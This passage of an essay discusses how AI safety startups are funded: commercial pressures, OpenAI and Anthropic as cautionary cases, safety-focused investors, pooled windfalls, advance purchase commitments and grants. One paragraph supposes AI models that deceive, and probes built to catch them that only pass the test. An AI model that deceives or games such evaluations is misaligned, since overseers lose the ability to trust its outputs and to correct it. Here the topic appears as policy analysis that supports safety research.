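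A more serious objection is that safety tools speed up the deployment and development of AI. Suppose an agent causes ten serious failures in every 10,000 tasks, and a monitor cuts that to four. If customers then trust the agent with three times as many tasks, the total rises from ten to 12, even though the monitor works as advertised. The agent's developer also earns more money, which it can spend on training stronger models.

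Commenters raised a version of this with Hobbhahn, who accepted that good monitors would probably make commercial AI more useful. He thought they were very unlikely to advance the strongest models, since developers already employ hundreds of people full-time to do that. His reply is convincing about research but less convincing about money, which one commenter pressed him on. Goodfire's work on hallucinations shows how hard it is to separate safety from commercial value, because a model that makes up fewer claims is both safer and easier to sell.

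Ralston and his critics disagree partly about what counts as a benefit. In *Accelerating Safely*, the statement that launched his fund, he takes the acceleration of AI as settled and asks only whether it can happen safely. He sees wider adoption as one of the rewards of safety, while people who want developers to slow down see it as a drawback. Sales figures can't settle that disagreement.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as warnings

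Critics cite OpenAI most often. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for computing, and restructured again in 2025. By 2024 it had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its US tax filing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that year that about half of the staff working on the safety of advanced AI had left.

A testing startup doesn't need billions of dollars to train models, so it avoids the strongest pressure on OpenAI. Other pressures remain, and Haize Labs changed direction after raising less than $14 million. OpenAI's history shows that a company can change direction despite a stated purpose and a nonprofit board, but it doesn't show how quickly a small company will do so, or that every one will.

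People disagree much more about Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with safety as its stated purpose. Critics say it now trains some of the strongest models in the world and so speeds up the race it warned about. Menlo's account gives them some support. Many people thought the market already had its winners when Menlo invested, but Menlo bet there was room for another, so by its account Anthropic added a competitor to the race.

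Anthropic's defenders point to decisions that went against its commercial interests. It refused the US defence secretary's demand to remove safeguards, although it risked losing a $200 million contract and being officially designated a supply-chain risk. It also gave its Mythos model first to selected partners so they could fix security flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic had done so, which suggests that a commercially successful company can push its rivals towards better practices.

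Both sides can be right. The refusals show that a company with investors can turn down money on principle, but not that Anthropic's existence makes the world safer, which depends on how fast its rivals would have moved without it. Anthropic is also a poor guide to how a company like Gray Swan will fare, since Gray Swan sells tests and trains no frontier models.

### Investors with a safety aim

If investors' goals push startups off course, founders could look for investors with different goals. Ralston's Safe AI Fund offers $100,000 and weekly meetings, according to the listing *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*. The money converts to shares at the next funding round, at a company valuation of no more than $10 million, so the fund gets at least 1% of the company before new investors' shares dilute it. If three rounds each sell a fifth of the company, a 1% stake falls to about 0.5%. A $300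 million sale would then return $1.5 million, 15 times the investment.

A fund that invests so little so early does not need to push for a $4 billion company, but its 0.5% stake also gives it almost no power over later investors who do. The Safe AI Fund introduces founders to leading venture firms, and McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that Ralston also coaches them on applying to Y Combinator, the startup programme he used to run. Founders who follow that path will soon have ordinary investors. The fund also invests broadly. Besides AIUC, it has backed Lucid Computing, which proves where an AI model is running, and Chimera Cybersecurity, which uses AI to defend small businesses from ordinary hackers.

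Juniper Ventures also defines its field widely. The *Juniper Ventures* page from MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, lists energy and computing alongside audits and interpretability among the "assurance" businesses Juniper wants to mentor. More energy and computing would also help developers train stronger models. According to DNV, the first three investments from Juniper's second fund were Apollo Research; Alien Labs, which verifies the identity of people and AI agents; and Workshop Labs, which builds private AI for sensitive data. Apollo's work is close to what safety researchers want, but the other two sell products that ordinary investors might also have backed.

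Halcyon Futures combines a nonprofit with a venture fund. Mike McCormick, a former venture capitalist, set up the nonprofit first, according to The Delphi Podcast. Having both lets him offer a grant when a project has nothing to sell, instead of steering it towards a product. In a profile on Founder Lodge, he says Halcyon helped launch more than 20 organisations in two years and helped them raise over $300 million. One or two large rounds could account for most of that money, and the figure doesn't show whether the organisations made AI safer.

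None of these three investors appears to have published its returns or how many of its companies kept their original purpose. Juniper launched its first fund only in 2024, so its results may not be clear for years. Each investor could usefully start by reporting which of its companies changed product after later investors joined.

### Windfalls, purchase promises and grants

Another proposal is for safety startups to own small parts of one another. Suppose 20 of them each put 2% of their shares into a common pool and split the proceeds equally. If one sold for $5 billion, the pool would receive $100 million and each startup's owners would get $5 million. A founder working on a difficult problem with few customers could then profit from another startup's sale, and would have less reason to abandon the problem to sell guardrails.

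The pool pays nothing until a company is sold, so it can't cover salaries in the meantime. Founders who expect to do well also have the least reason to join. No group of AI safety startups appears to have tried such an agreement.

Advance purchase commitments have worked better elsewhere. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and more than 150 million children had received them by 2020. The pledge gave manufacturers a market that the patients couldn't have provided. But those vaccines were already close to completion, so the scheme is stronger evidence that commitments can expand production than that they can spur invention.

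For AI safety, the hard part would be writing the contract. Donors or governments might promise $50 million for a probe that catches 90% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on no more than 1% of honest ones. The tests would have to use models the sellers had never seen, or sellers would build probes that worked only on the test. Even then, researchers would have to train the test models to deceive, and a probe that caught those might miss a model that had learned to deceive by itself. No buyer seems to have made such a promise yet. Such promises would suit problems with a clear test, such as containing a model during a cyber evaluation, much better than deception.

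Grants have the longest record of funding work that nobody will buy. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for independent research in fields including economics and the theory of computation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money and says it has no influence over which projects are funded. The AI Safety Fund, which developers and donors set up in 2023 with over $10 million, received more than 100 proposals for one group of grants (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Larger organisations can also rely on grants. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, raised over $30 million from several funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*).

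These figures show only that the money reached researchers. Nobody has published a good comparison of what a million dollars achieves at a nonprofit and at a startup. Grants also have conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but is expected to give $250 million in 2026, according to the funder list. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so researchers who study OpenAI's models could come to depend on money that grows with the company's value.

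Hobbhahn suggests paying for six months of work before a team chooses a legal form. If the team finds a product that serves both customers and safety, the money becomes an investment in a public benefit corporation. Otherwise it becomes a donation to a nonprofit. He names four programmes that come close to this, including Seldon Lab and Catalyze Impact. With this arrangement, Apollo would not have had to price its research before moving it into a company. It would work best if someone other than the prospective investor decided whether the team had found such a product, because an investor who gets shares only if it has would have a reason to say yes.
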